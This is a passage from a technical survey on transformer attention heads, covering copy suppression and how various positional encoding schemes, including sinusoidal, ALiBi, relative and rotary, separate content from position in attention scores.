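A model may also use a head it barely needs for suppression. Among training sets with similar average gaps, the ones with the least varied gaps led the model to almost switch off one head. More variation led to suppression, and still more led the heads to split the numbers between them.

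### Copying first, suppression later

McDougall and colleagues tentatively suggested three reasons why language models develop suppression heads: to reduce overconfidence, to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or to stop a model with a shared embedding matrix from predicting the current token again. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

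Evidence from training fits the second reason. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on the naming task at many points in training. In one of their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives someone a drink, so the model should name Mary as the recipient. Early in training, the models got worse at this task and favored "John". At its lowest point, the model with 160 million parameters chose the correct name in 32% of cases.

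Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the problem to heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name moved the model's preference towards the correct name. The head that later does most to suppress "John" gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at this stage, and 85% a thousand training steps later.

They also put the fully trained head's weights into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' average preference for the correct name. In the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the same procedure closed 68% and 41%. Suppression therefore explains much but not all of the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression.

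The Pythia head lowers the wrong name's score, while head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score in the same task because it responds to whatever earlier layers predict. The attention and output measurements in Pythia don't establish that its suppression head also responds to earlier layers' predictions.

### Suppression in newer models

In larger models, suppression can be spread over many heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B a list of sentences labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They identified 24 heads, which they called brakes, that suppress the most recent label. Removing all 24 raised the log-probability of the correct label, relative to the other one, by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. No single brake had an effect larger than 0.13.

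Although the brakes look harmful by this average, without them the model tends to output whichever label came last, because the heads that retrieve labels favour recent ones. Gao and Gao compare the brakes to copy suppression, but they identified the brakes by the effect of removing them, not by their OV matrices.

A head can also suppress tokens related to the one it attends to. The diagonal of the expanded OV matrix doesn't show this. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, where each token places one digit in one cell. Some heads attend to a group of rows or columns, or to one box, and lower the logits for repeating a digit there. For example, if a column already has a 5, a head that attends to that column suppresses the tokens that would place a 5 in its other cells. Removing one of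 three such heads raised the logits of illegal moves in the area it attends to by 0.94 to 1.69 on average, and slightly lowered them elsewhere.

Models can also make an answer less likely without a negative OV matrix. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". In Gemma 3-12B, several heads that normally support "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" when the question is negated, so they add less to the logit for "Madrid". Restoring what these heads normally take from "Spain" made the model favour "Madrid" again. The change comes from the attention pattern, as it does in the head that picks out the foreign city in a list, so it can't be detected from the OV matrix alone. This kind of suppression is often too weak: the eight models tested repeated their answer after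 negation on between 37% and 71% of the questions they had answered correctly.

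## Content and position when position is added

If a first-layer head compared only token embeddings, shuffling the earlier tokens of a text would not change its output at the last position, because each token would keep its score and its value vector. To make word order matter, the original transformer and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding. Attention scores then depend on both the tokens and their positions, and in the first layer the two can be separated with simple algebra.

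### Four terms

Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, and p_i the vector for that position. For a destination at i and a source at j, the residual vectors are e_i + p_i and e_j + p_j. Leaving layer normalization aside, the numerator of the attention score is

(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, showed. An invented head illustrates what each can do:

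| Term | Formula | Example of a head that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Content-content | e_i^T W_QK e_j | Attends from verbs to nouns, wherever they stand |
| Content-position | e_i^T W_QK p_j | Attends from a question mark to the first position in the text |
| Position-content | p_i^T W_QK e_j | Attends to line breaks, more strongly from later positions |
| Position-position | p_i^T W_QK p_j | Attends from each position to the one before it |

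One head can combine several terms. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of every noun and 3 to the score of the previous position. A noun in the previous position scores 6, and a noun anywhere else scores 3. After the softmax, the noun in the previous position gets about 20 times as much weight as any other noun.

The content-position term depends on the source token's absolute position, not on its distance from the destination. The embedding of "York" can therefore favour position 7, but this term cannot directly favour the token just before "York".

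Softmax removes whatever is the same for all sources, so the average token embedding and the average position vector matter only on the destination side. There, the average embedding, multiplied by W_QK p_j, gives every destination token the same preference for certain source positions. The average position vector likewise gives every destination position the same preference for certain source tokens. So a mixed term, which pairs content with position, may contain a preference that depends only on the source.

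The size of each term also depends on an arbitrary choice. If we add a vector c to every token embedding and subtract it from every position vector, their sums and the scores stay the same, but the four terms change. O'Desky proves that a score of this kind splits in only one way into a part that depends on both contents, parts that depend on only one, and a constant, but that result takes the position vectors as given. We can remove the ambiguity by subtracting the average embedding from every embedding and the average position vector from every position vector before comparing the terms.

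*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) plots the four terms for BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. The two mixed terms looked nearly uniform across positions. Ke and colleagues expected this, since there is little reason to tie a word's meaning to its absolute position. BERT's training also joins sentences from different documents, so a word can turn up almost anywhere. The plots cover one model and one batch of sentences, and they could easily hide a strong preference in only a few tokens, such as the question mark in the table.

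### Selecting the previous token

The position-position term can pick out a distance even though each position vector describes only an absolute position. In the original transformer, these vectors consist of sines and cosines at many frequencies. Take a single frequency ω, so that

p_i = (cos ωi, sin ωi)

This is a point on a circle, and moving one position further in the text turns it by the angle ω. Let W_QK rotate vectors by ω as well. Then W_QK p_j has the angle ωj + ω, and its dot product with p_i is the cosine of the difference between their angles:

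p_i^T W_QK p_j = cos(ωi − ωj − ω) = cos(ω(i − j) − ω)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when i − j = 1, that is, when j is the previous token. A rotation by 3ω would select the token three back, and a rotation by 0 would select the current token. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to explain how their one-layer models can have heads that prefer certain relative positions, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

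For a head to prefer the same distance everywhere in a text, the matrix W_QK has to be a rotation, possibly scaled. If its rows were (1, 0) and (0, −1), which flip the second coordinate, the term would be cos(ω(i + j)), which depends on the sum of the two positions and has little use in language. Any 2 by 2 matrix is the sum of a scaled rotation and a scaled flip, so the head must learn to keep the flip small.

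A single frequency gives a poor previous-token head. If ω is small, the cosine hardly changes from one position to the next. If ω is large, the peak is sharper but soon repeats. Adding up several frequencies, each with its own rotation, solves both problems:

| Source position | ω = 1 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 back | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 back | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.49 |
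| 7 back | 0.96 | −0.23 | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| 64 back | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

(The sums use unrounded cosines.) Suppose the head multiplies all these numbers by 10. With ω = 1 alone, the previous token would get only 1.5 times as much weight as the token seven back. With ω = 0.1 alone, it would get 1.05 times as much weight as the token two back. With all three values of ω, the first ratio rises to about 1.8 million and the second to about 160.

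In the last row, 64 positions back, all three cosines are close to 1 again, so a long text needs even lower frequencies. The slowest wave in the original transformer takes about 63,000 positions to repeat.

Each frequency takes up two dimensions of the head's queries and keys, so a head with d_head = 64 can use at most 32 frequencies. A perfect previous-token table for a text of 2,048 tokens would have ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it a rank of 2,047. The head can only approximate this table because its scores have a rank of at most 64. The approximation is good enough if the previous token's score is clearly higher than the rest, because softmax then gives that token most of the attention.

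GPT-2 learns its position vectors instead of using fixed waves. The derivation still applies if training makes these vectors roughly sinusoidal, which Elhage and colleagues assume it does. If it doesn't, one can compute a table of the position-position term for every pair of positions. With GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, the table has about a million entries, far fewer than an expanded QK matrix has.

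### Where position enters the model

If the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, they also enter the value side. From source j, a head writes its attention weight times

W_OV (e_j + p_j) = W_OV e_j + W_OV p_j

so it can copy a token's position as well as its content. Elhage and colleagues compare position vectors to addresses, and point out that a model can do arithmetic with them.

Adding position vectors to the residual stream makes possible a second kind of induction head, which doesn't need a previous-token head. In the sequence A B … A, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position vector to the second. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this copied vector in its query. Its W_QK rotates position vectors in the opposite direction from that of a previous-token head, so it attends to the position after the first A,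 which holds B.

The toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied can't do this, because their position vectors never enter the residual stream. Each layer adds them just before multiplying by W_Q and W_K:

q_i = W_Q (x_i + p_i)

k_j = W_K (x_j + p_j)

v_j = W_V x_j

So this design may be part of the reason induction heads in these models use keys that carry the previous token. GPT-2 could use either method.

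*Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) introduced a similar design so that a model could process a long text in chunks and reuse the vectors it had stored for the previous chunk. A token needs a new position when a later chunk refers back to it, so a stored vector that already contained the old position would be wrong. Leaving position out of the values keeps it out of everything the layer writes.

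Adding the same known p_i at every layer also makes the model easier to interpret, because the four-term expansion is then exact in each one, with x_i in place of e_i.

However, x_i may still contain some positional information. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that a model that processes text from left to right can potentially detect position without any explicit encoding. For example, suppose a model adds no position vectors to the stream, and one of its heads gives equal weight to every available token. If the text starts with a special token that has a distinctive value vector, the head writes half of that vector at position 2 and a tenth of it at position 10. Later layers can estimate the position from the size of this contribution.

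### Adding a penalty to the score

A model can also leave the queries and keys alone and change the score directly. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed attention with linear biases, or ALiBi:

score = x_dest^T W_QK x_source / sqrt(d_head) − m (i − j)

The slope m is a positive number that differs between heads and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For equal content scores, the attention weight halves about every 1.4 tokens of distance in the steepest head and about every 177 in the shallowest. A source 20 tokens back needs a content score 10 points higher than the current token's to get the same weight in the steepest head, but only 0.08 higher in the shallowest.

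The distance penalty equals −mi + mj. Softmax cancels −mi, leaving only mj, a bonus that grows linearly with the source's position in the text. The penalty can therefore favour recent tokens, but it can't by itself give the previous token the most weight, because the current token always gets more when content scores are equal.

Google's T5 model is more flexible. According to Ke and colleagues, T5 learns a separate number for each distance and adds it to the attention score, so a head could learn to give the previous token the largest number. All source tokens beyond a certain distance share the same number. *Translution* (2025) describes similar learned numbers in image models such as Swin Transformer, which depend on the horizontal and vertical offset between two parts of an image.

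In all these designs, position affects the attention score only by adding a number that doesn't depend on the tokens. W_QK can therefore deal with content alone, and the value vectors contain no position vector. This makes the heads easier to interpret than GPT-2's.

ALiBi was meant to let models handle longer texts than those they had trained on. A model with sinusoidal vectors, trained on 512-token texts, improved when given up to 20 more tokens and got worse beyond about 50 more. With ALiBi, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 1,024 tokens predicted texts of 2,048 tokens as well as a sinusoidal model trained on that length. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes, but those models didn't extend well to longer texts.

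### Separate weights for position

When a model adds position to the embedding, one W_QK has to handle all four terms. Several designs give position its own weights.

Dai and colleagues also wanted to reuse stored vectors from an earlier chunk of text. In their Transformer-XL, a vector r_{i−j} for the distance between the two tokens replaces the source's position vector, and it has its own key matrix. Writing W_KE for the content key matrix and W_KR for the distance key matrix, the four terms in the first layer become

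e_i^T W_Q^T W_KE e_j

e_i^T W_Q^T W_KR r_{i−j}

u^T W_KE e_j

v^T W_KR r_{i−j}

The learned vectors u and v replace the destination's position in the query and are the same at every position. The third term is therefore a general preference for certain tokens, and the fourth for certain distances. The second term makes the preferred distance depend on the destination token, which absolute position vectors can't do directly. When the destination is "York", for example, this term can raise the score of the token just before it.

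Ke and colleagues went further and removed both mixed terms. Their design, TUPE, calculates content-content and position-position scores with separate matrices and adds them. The position matrices are the same in every layer, so the model calculates the position scores once and reuses them. TUPE averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.96 for a comparable BERT model. More than half of this gain came from one test, judging whether sentences are grammatical. TUPE also treats BERT's special summary token differently, so these figures don't show how much the separation itself helped.

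He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, made nearly the opposite choice. Each token has a content vector, and each distance has its own vector. They kept the content-content term and both mixed terms but dropped the position-position term, reasoning that it adds little once positions are relative. They argue that whether two words belong together depends on both their content and their distance. For example, "deep" and "learning" are much more closely related when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences.

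| Design | Content-content | Content-position | Position-content | Position-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position added to embeddings | Yes | Absolute | Absolute | Absolute |
| Transformer-XL | Yes | Relative | Same at every destination | Relative |
| TUPE | Yes | No | No | Absolute |
| DeBERTa | Yes | Relative | Relative | No |
| ALiBi | Yes | No | No | Fixed penalty |

TUPE and DeBERTa consider different mixed terms, so their conclusions about whether such terms are useful only seem to disagree. Ke and colleagues point out that TUPE's evidence is about words and absolute positions, while the mixed terms in DeBERTa relate words to distances. A word may well have a typical distance to its partner without having a typical place in the text.

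DeBERTa drops the position-position term, but its heads may still be able to attend to the previous token. If the content vectors have a large average, the product of that average and the distance vectors gives every token the same preference for certain distances.

DeBERTa adds absolute positions only after the last transformer layer, before it predicts the missing words. He et al. explain why it needs them with the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall". If "store" and "mall" are both missing, each gap follows "new", and absolute position helps show which one is the subject.

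Most large open models now rotate queries and keys instead of using any of these designs. Of the models O'Desky plots, Mistral-Small-24B rotates them, while the older gpt2-large adds position vectors. Small research models still add position vectors. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) compares learned position vectors with a relative design in which each head learns its own vectors for distances.

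### Estimating position in later layers

In a model such as GPT-2, the four-term expansion is exact only in the first layer. By layer 6, the residual vector at position i contains the original e_i + p_i, but also content and positions that heads have copied from elsewhere and the outputs of several MLP layers. MLP layers are nonlinear, so their output doesn't split into a part from e_i and a part from p_i.

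One way to estimate the positional part is to average over many texts. Write x_{c,i} for the vector a head reads at position i of text c, after layer normalization. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each position i, average x_{c,i} over all texts.
2. Average the results over all positions to get an overall mean μ. Subtract μ from each position's average to get pos_i.
3. For each text, treat whatever remains as content: r_{c,i} = x_{c,i} − μ − pos_i.

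Different texts have different words at position i, so their content averages out, while the effect of the position stays. Before the first layer, and without normalization, this gives the right answer if each token is equally common at all positions. The average at position i is then p_i plus the average token embedding, and step 2 leaves p_i minus the average position vector.

Substituting the three parts into both sides of the score gives nine terms. Those with μ on the source side cancel in the softmax, which leaves

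(μ + pos_i + r_{c,i})^T W_QK (pos_j + r_{c,j})

The part (μ + pos_i)^T W_QK pos_j is the same for every text, so one can plot it as a table of positions. If the largest entry in each row is at j = i − 1, the head has a built-in bias toward the previous token. The other terms depend on the text.

This method assumes that content doesn't vary systematically with position. But documents often begin with titles, names and capitalized words. If every sample starts at the beginning of a document, the averages for the first few positions will reflect title content as well as position, and the method will count both as positional. Starting each sample at a random point in a document reduces this problem.

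Later positions have more text before them. At position 500, heads in earlier layers may have gathered information about the text's topic and language that wasn't available at position 3. Part of the position term pos_i may therefore reflect how much text came before position i, even if no head uses that part to locate tokens.

The method also assumes that a position adds the same vector in every text. Suppose position 10 adds a vector d in half the texts and −d in the other half, depending on the content. The average is zero, so the method finds no positional effect.

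Counting positions from the start of the text may be the wrong choice. A head that attends to the first word of the current sentence depends on position, but sentences begin at different places in different texts, so averaging by token number blurs this information and leaves it in the content part. The same applies to the three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 that represents an item's place in a list. Finding such directions requires averaging over tokens with the same place in their sentence or list, which means knowing beforehand what kind of position the head uses.

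## Content and position under rotary encoding

Su and colleagues proposed rotary encoding in 2021, and Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 all use it. Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions just before it compares them, and the model adds no position vectors. The head doesn't rotate its values, so W_OV works as before. But on the query-key side, position now multiplies content, so the four-term expansion no longer applies.

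### A different QK matrix for each distance

In a head with d_head = 64, rotary encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into 32 pairs and rotates each pair in its own plane at its own frequency ω. With the usual settings, the frequencies run from 1 radian per token down to about 0.00013. The fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000.

Let R_i be the matrix that turns each plane clockwise by ω times i. (Turning the other way would only change the signs of the angles.) For a destination at position i and a source at position j, the numerator of the score is

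(R_i W_Q x_dest)^T (R_j W_K x_source) = x_dest^T W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K x_source

The transpose of a rotation reverses it, so R_i^T R_j turns each plane counterclockwise by ω(i − j). Writing Δ for the distance i − j and R(Δ) for this combined rotation gives

x_dest^T W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K x_source

Under rotary encoding, the positions of the query and key affect the attention score only through the distance Δ between them. The matrix between the two residual vectors, W_QK(Δ) = W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K, is different at each distance and equals the ordinary W_QK only at Δ = 0.

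Inside one plane, let the query have length a and angle α, and the key length b and angle β. The rotation adds ωΔ to the key's angle. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the plane contributes

a b cos(ωΔ + φ), with φ = β − α

*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula. Each wave's amplitude ab and phase φ come from the content of the two residual vectors. The head adds up 32 of these waves to get the score.

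For example, suppose that q = k = (1, 0) in some plane, which is a perfect match with amplitude 1 and phase 0:

| Distance | Contribution if ω = 1 | Contribution if ω = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

At distance 3, the match in the fast plane lowers the source token's score. Doubling the key's length would make the plane's contribution −1.98, so a stronger match would lower the score further. If either vector were zero in this plane, the contribution would be zero at every distance.

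*You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) objects to this coupling of content and position. To strongly prefer the previous token, a head needs long or well-aligned queries and keys, so how well it can use position depends on the content vectors.

Heads can reduce this problem by giving nearly all tokens the same query and the same key in some plane. The amplitude and phase are then almost constant, so the plane adds a fixed function of distance to the attention score. That function peaks at the previous token when φ = −ω. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) reports this arrangement in Phi-1, a small model for writing code. In the model's fastest-rotating plane, where ω = 1, the heads with the longest average keys had an angle of about 1 radian between their average query and average key.

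If we split each query and key into its average and a remainder, the score has four terms, as in the old expansion. The product of the two averages depends only on distance. The other three terms depend on both content and distance, because R(Δ) appears in all of them. So we can isolate a purely positional term, but not a purely content-based one.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues mainly object that the phase lets a token's content change the distance at which a plane responds most strongly. Their alternative, PoPE, makes every query and key coordinate positive, treats it as a length, and gives each frequency a learned phase that is the same for all tokens. The score is still a product of content and position, but content now controls only the amplitudes.

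One test required models to find a given character in a string and then name the character a certain number of places to its left or right. Rotary models averaged 11% accuracy and PoPE models 95%. The difference was much smaller on ordinary text, where PoPE lowered perplexity from 15.85 to 15.45 at 774 million parameters. In the smallest model, the gain disappeared when the coordinates could be negative. This makes sense because a negative length is the same as a half-turn phase shift, which would let content influence the phase again.

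### Distance zero as the content part

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, separates content from position by treating the matrix at distance zero as content and everything else as a perturbation:

W_QK(Δ) = W_QK(0) + P(Δ)

P(Δ) = W_Q^T (R(Δ) − I) W_K

Here I is the identity matrix. The ratio ρ compares the sizes of the two parts:

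ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖W_QK(0)‖²

The bars denote Frobenius norms, and the average runs over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length. For a head with a single plane, in which the two rows of W_Q are perpendicular and equally long, the ratio at each distance is 2 − 2 cos(ωΔ). Averaging over the distances 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives ρ = 2.34 for ω = 1 and ρ = 0.00002 for ω = 0.001.

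Computing ρ requires only the weights. Bento compared it with how strongly each head behaves like an induction head on repeated random sequences:

| Model | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

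The negative correlations fit what induction heads do, because these heads have to recognize a repeated token however far back it is. Bento calls a low ρ necessary but not sufficient for induction. The requirement is loose in Mistral-7B, where hundreds of heads fall in the lowest 30%.

Bento also used ρ to decide which heads to modify when adapting a model to longer texts. The method, YaRN, slows down rotations so that long distances produce angles that occurred in training. This can make short distances harder to tell apart. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, tested a simpler method that divides every frequency by the same number. They trained a small model to attend to a token at a fixed distance. When they halved the frequencies, it attended about twice as far back.

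Bento applied YaRN with a factor of 4 either to all heads of Mistral-7B or only to the half with the highest ρ, and measured perplexity:

| Version of Mistral-7B | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| YaRN on all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| YaRN on the half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Modifying half the heads did less damage than modifying all of them, but the unmodified model was far better at both lengths. Both lengths fall within the context Mistral-7B was built for, so the test doesn't show that the method extends that context. Bento also didn't try modifying a random half of the heads, which might also have done less damage simply because fewer heads changed.

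Bento stresses that ρ measures a head's capacity to respond to position, not how much it does so on a given text. A head with a high ρ may still ignore position, while a head with ρ = 0 can't respond to it at any of the sampled distances. In practice, no ordinary rotary head reaches zero. If W_Q and W_K have full rank, P(Δ) is zero only when every plane returns to its starting point, and the fastest plane never does so exactly at a whole number of tokens. A small but nonzero ρ doesn't guarantee a weak response to position, because the Frobenius norm weights every direction in the residual stream equally. The head could still respond strongly along the few directions that real residual vectors use most.

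Using distance zero as the reference is also open to question, because it describes only a token attending to itself. It is convenient because the rotation disappears there and leaves the familiar matrix W_Q^T W_K. But suppose a head has q = (1, 0) and k = (0, −1) in a plane with ω = 1. The plane then contributes sin Δ, which is 0 at distance 0 and 0.84 at distance 1. Bento's split would count the whole contribution as positional, even though doubling the query doubles it.

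We could also shift the reference distance without changing the model's behaviour. If the code rotated every key by one extra position, replacing W_K with R(1) W_K would restore the original scores. The unrotated matrix would then be the old W_QK(1), so the same split would treat distance one as content. Bento doesn't report how ρ or its correlations would change with another reference distance. We could instead average W_QK(Δ) over many distances, which would mostly cancel the fast planes and leave the slow ones as the content part.

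### Moving the tokens around

We can also change which token stands where and see what happens to the scores, instead of splitting the matrix. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) keep the destination fixed and permute the vectors at the earlier positions. On a given text, a head is positional if each position keeps its score whichever token stands there, and symbolic if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. These definitions don't need a reference distance and apply to any position encoding.

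They prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Take two of these tokens at random. To get from the score of the first to the score of the second, put the second token in the first one's place, then move it back to its own position. The difference between the two scores is the sum of the changes in these two steps. The first change is zero for a positional head, and the second is zero for a symbolic one. Averaging the squares over all choices gives

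variance of the scores ≤ average squared change from replacing the token + average squared change from moving it

If both averages are close to zero, all the scores must be nearly equal.

One way to measure how positional or symbolic real heads are is to divide a text into blocks, swap two of them, and compare the average attention weights at the two places before and after. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.2) before the swap. If they stay the same, the positional score, which is a cosine similarity, is 1. If they become (0.2, 0.6), the attention has moved with the tokens and the symbolic score is 1. The final scores are averages over many swaps, with more weight given to swaps between blocks that receive very different attention. The two scores aren't exact opposites. A head whose weights stay the same in this example still has a symbolic score of 0.6, because that is the cosine similarity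 between (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6).

Urrutia and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2 2B on a text of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Symbolic behaviour was most common when the answer was at the start of the list, and positional behaviour increased as the answer moved towards the end. These scores therefore describe what a head does on a particular text, whereas ρ is a fixed property of its weights.

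When each of a head's 128 planes was treated as a small separate head, the slowest planes were symbolic and moderately fast ones were positional. The fastest planes scored high on both measures, which Urrutia and colleagues attribute to nearly uniform attention. This may partly come from the method, which averages attention over whole sentences, because a wave that repeats about every six tokens would largely cancel within a sentence.

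They also trained one-head models with a single plane of a chosen frequency. Naming the symbol at a given position required a plane that rotated fast enough to tell neighbouring positions apart but slowly enough not to repeat within the text. Finding the entry for a given symbol required a slow plane. A third task, finding the last entry for a symbol that occurs more than once, was impossible with one plane but possible with two, one unrotated and one rotating slowly. The unrotated plane can match the symbol while the rotating one favours the most recent match.

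### How positional and symbolic heads develop

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) used the same scores to follow heads during training. They trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two tasks that require up to four steps. In the number task, each number is how many tokens to go back for the next step. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of the pair to visit next.

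At the start of training, attention was nearly uniform, so both scores were high. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, the important heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads to follow the numbers and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. The model learned one-step number problems first and longer ones later, as more positional heads appeared. It learned letter problems of all lengths almost at once, when a symbolic head formed in the last layer.

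The amplitude-and-phase formula explains how a head can attend as many tokens back as a number specifies. In Urrutia and colleagues' construction, all source tokens have the same key direction, and each number sets the angle of the query. For the number 2, the phase is −2ω, so the wave peaks two tokens back. In one layer of the trained model, queries and keys were arranged similarly in the most influential plane. Such a head depends on content-controlled phase, which PoPE removes. A PoPE head would presumably have to select the distance by changing the amplitudes of waves with different fixed phases.

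The constructions also predict that the number task gets harder in longer texts, because a single plane has to fit all the positions around one circle and neighbouring scores move closer together. For a text of 100 tokens and the frequencies used in the paper's models, the gap between the best score and the second best is at most 0.002 for following a number, compared with 0.13 for matching a letter. In an unrotated plane, the letter gap wouldn't shrink with length.

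The trained models behaved as predicted. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while on the number task it fell almost immediately. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered one-step versions of both tasks without a reasoning step. With 100 tokens, they got more than 65% of the letter problems right but fewer than 10% of the number problems. But these models may have failed to count back through a long list for reasons unrelated to rotary encoding.

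### Fast planes and slow planes

One simple summary of these results is that fast planes handle position and slow planes handle content. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to Barbero and colleagues (2024), who found that in trained rotary models, queries and keys are longest in the slowest planes. These planes hardly rotate over typical distances, so they can match content regardless of its position. Barbero and colleagues therefore suggested leaving the slowest planes unrotated.

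Karypis and colleagues tested this suggestion by leaving the slowest quarter of the planes unrotated. Perplexity fell slightly at 608 million parameters, from 13.880 to 13.866, and rose slightly at 52 million, from 30.245 to 30.270. They also trained models that learn their own frequencies, with one adjustable number for each of the 32 planes. This lowered perplexity at both sizes, to 13.809 for the larger model and 29.948 for the smaller. The fast planes stayed close to their usual frequencies, while most of the slow ones slowed down until they barely rotated.

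One slow plane in each of the six models examined was a clear exception. It dominated the effect of distance on the scores, lowering them as distance grew. It completed a turn in about 2.2 times the training length, so it made slightly less than half a turn over the longest training texts. In models with ordinary fixed frequencies, the positional signal was weaker and spread over several planes.

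Wu and colleagues argue that slow planes also encode position, but more coarsely. The trade-off between sharpness and range is the same as for sinusoidal position vectors. Wu and colleagues measure how well a frequency ω separates distances Δ by the average value of 1 − cos(ωΔ). If the relevant information lies up to W tokens back, and frequencies that turn more than half a circle over that range are excluded, they show that the best frequency is π/W, which makes exactly half a turn. If W is the training length, a full turn takes twice that length, close to the 2.2 times that Karypis and colleagues observed.

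To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small models on sequences of blocks, where the tokens in each block shared a hidden value. Models trained on longer blocks used lower frequencies. The average frequency was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π. In larger models trained on school maths problems, longer chains of operations also led to lower frequencies. This is good evidence that the training data determines which planes a model uses. It doesn't show whether a given slow plane is mainly comparing content or tracking distance, because the theory covers only how well a frequency separates distances.

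Jonasson's rotary offset features are slow planes that carry both content and position. Each makes less than one full turn over the context and contributes less at every later distance than at distance zero. Their queries and keys are often unusually long. In Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 30% of the planes turn slowly enough to qualify, but these include 92% to 100% of the planes with very long keys.

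In one head of Phi-1, a plane with ω = 0.001 lowered the score of almost every token, by about 35 at distance zero. This penalty hardly changed over the first 50 tokens, so softmax cancelled it. At longer distances it grew and prevented the head from attending to tokens where the faster waves peaked again. The plane's effect also depended on content. Among more than 800 tokens, it raised the scores of only two, the end-of-text token and the first newline, which became the head's attention sinks.

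Whether a plane rotates enough to matter depends on the distance between the query and the key. With ω = 0.001, a perfect match contributes 0.999 at 50 tokens and −0.46 at 2,048.

### What remains of the basis freedom

Without rotation, a head can change its query and key coordinates with any invertible matrix M and keep the same scores. With rotation, this change replaces R(Δ) in the middle of the score with M^{-1} R(Δ) M. The scores stay the same at every distance Δ only if the two are equal, so M has to commute with all the rotations, as Bento and Seabra note.

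If all the frequencies differ, such an M can't mix the planes. Within each plane, it can only rotate the query and the key by the same angle, multiply one by a number, and divide the other by it. That leaves two free numbers per plane, or 64 for a head with d_head = 64, instead of 4,096. The values aren't rotated, so their change of basis can still be any invertible matrix.

Rotary encoding makes some previously arbitrary quantities meaningful. Within a plane, the angle between a query and a key doesn't depend on the remaining choice of coordinates, and neither does the angle between two keys. The cosine between two whole keys is still arbitrary, because each plane can be scaled separately.

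Under rotary encoding, the multiplied-out matrix W_QK(0) no longer fully describes how a head compares tokens. Suppose M swaps the coordinates of a fast plane with those of a slow one, in both the queries and the keys. W_QK(0) and its eigenvalues and singular vectors stay the same. But a match that used to add to the attention score at any distance within a paragraph now changes sign after a few tokens.

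A complete description needs two matrices for each plane. Let W_Q^m and W_K^m be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to plane m, and let J be a rotation by 90 degrees. Then

W_QK(Δ) = sum over m of [cos(ω_m Δ) (W_Q^m)^T W_K^m + sin(ω_m Δ) (W_Q^m)^T J W_K^m]

For a head with 32 planes, this gives 64 matrices of rank at most 2, which together cover every distance. The same two directions in the residual stream can therefore interact strongly at one distance and weakly at another.

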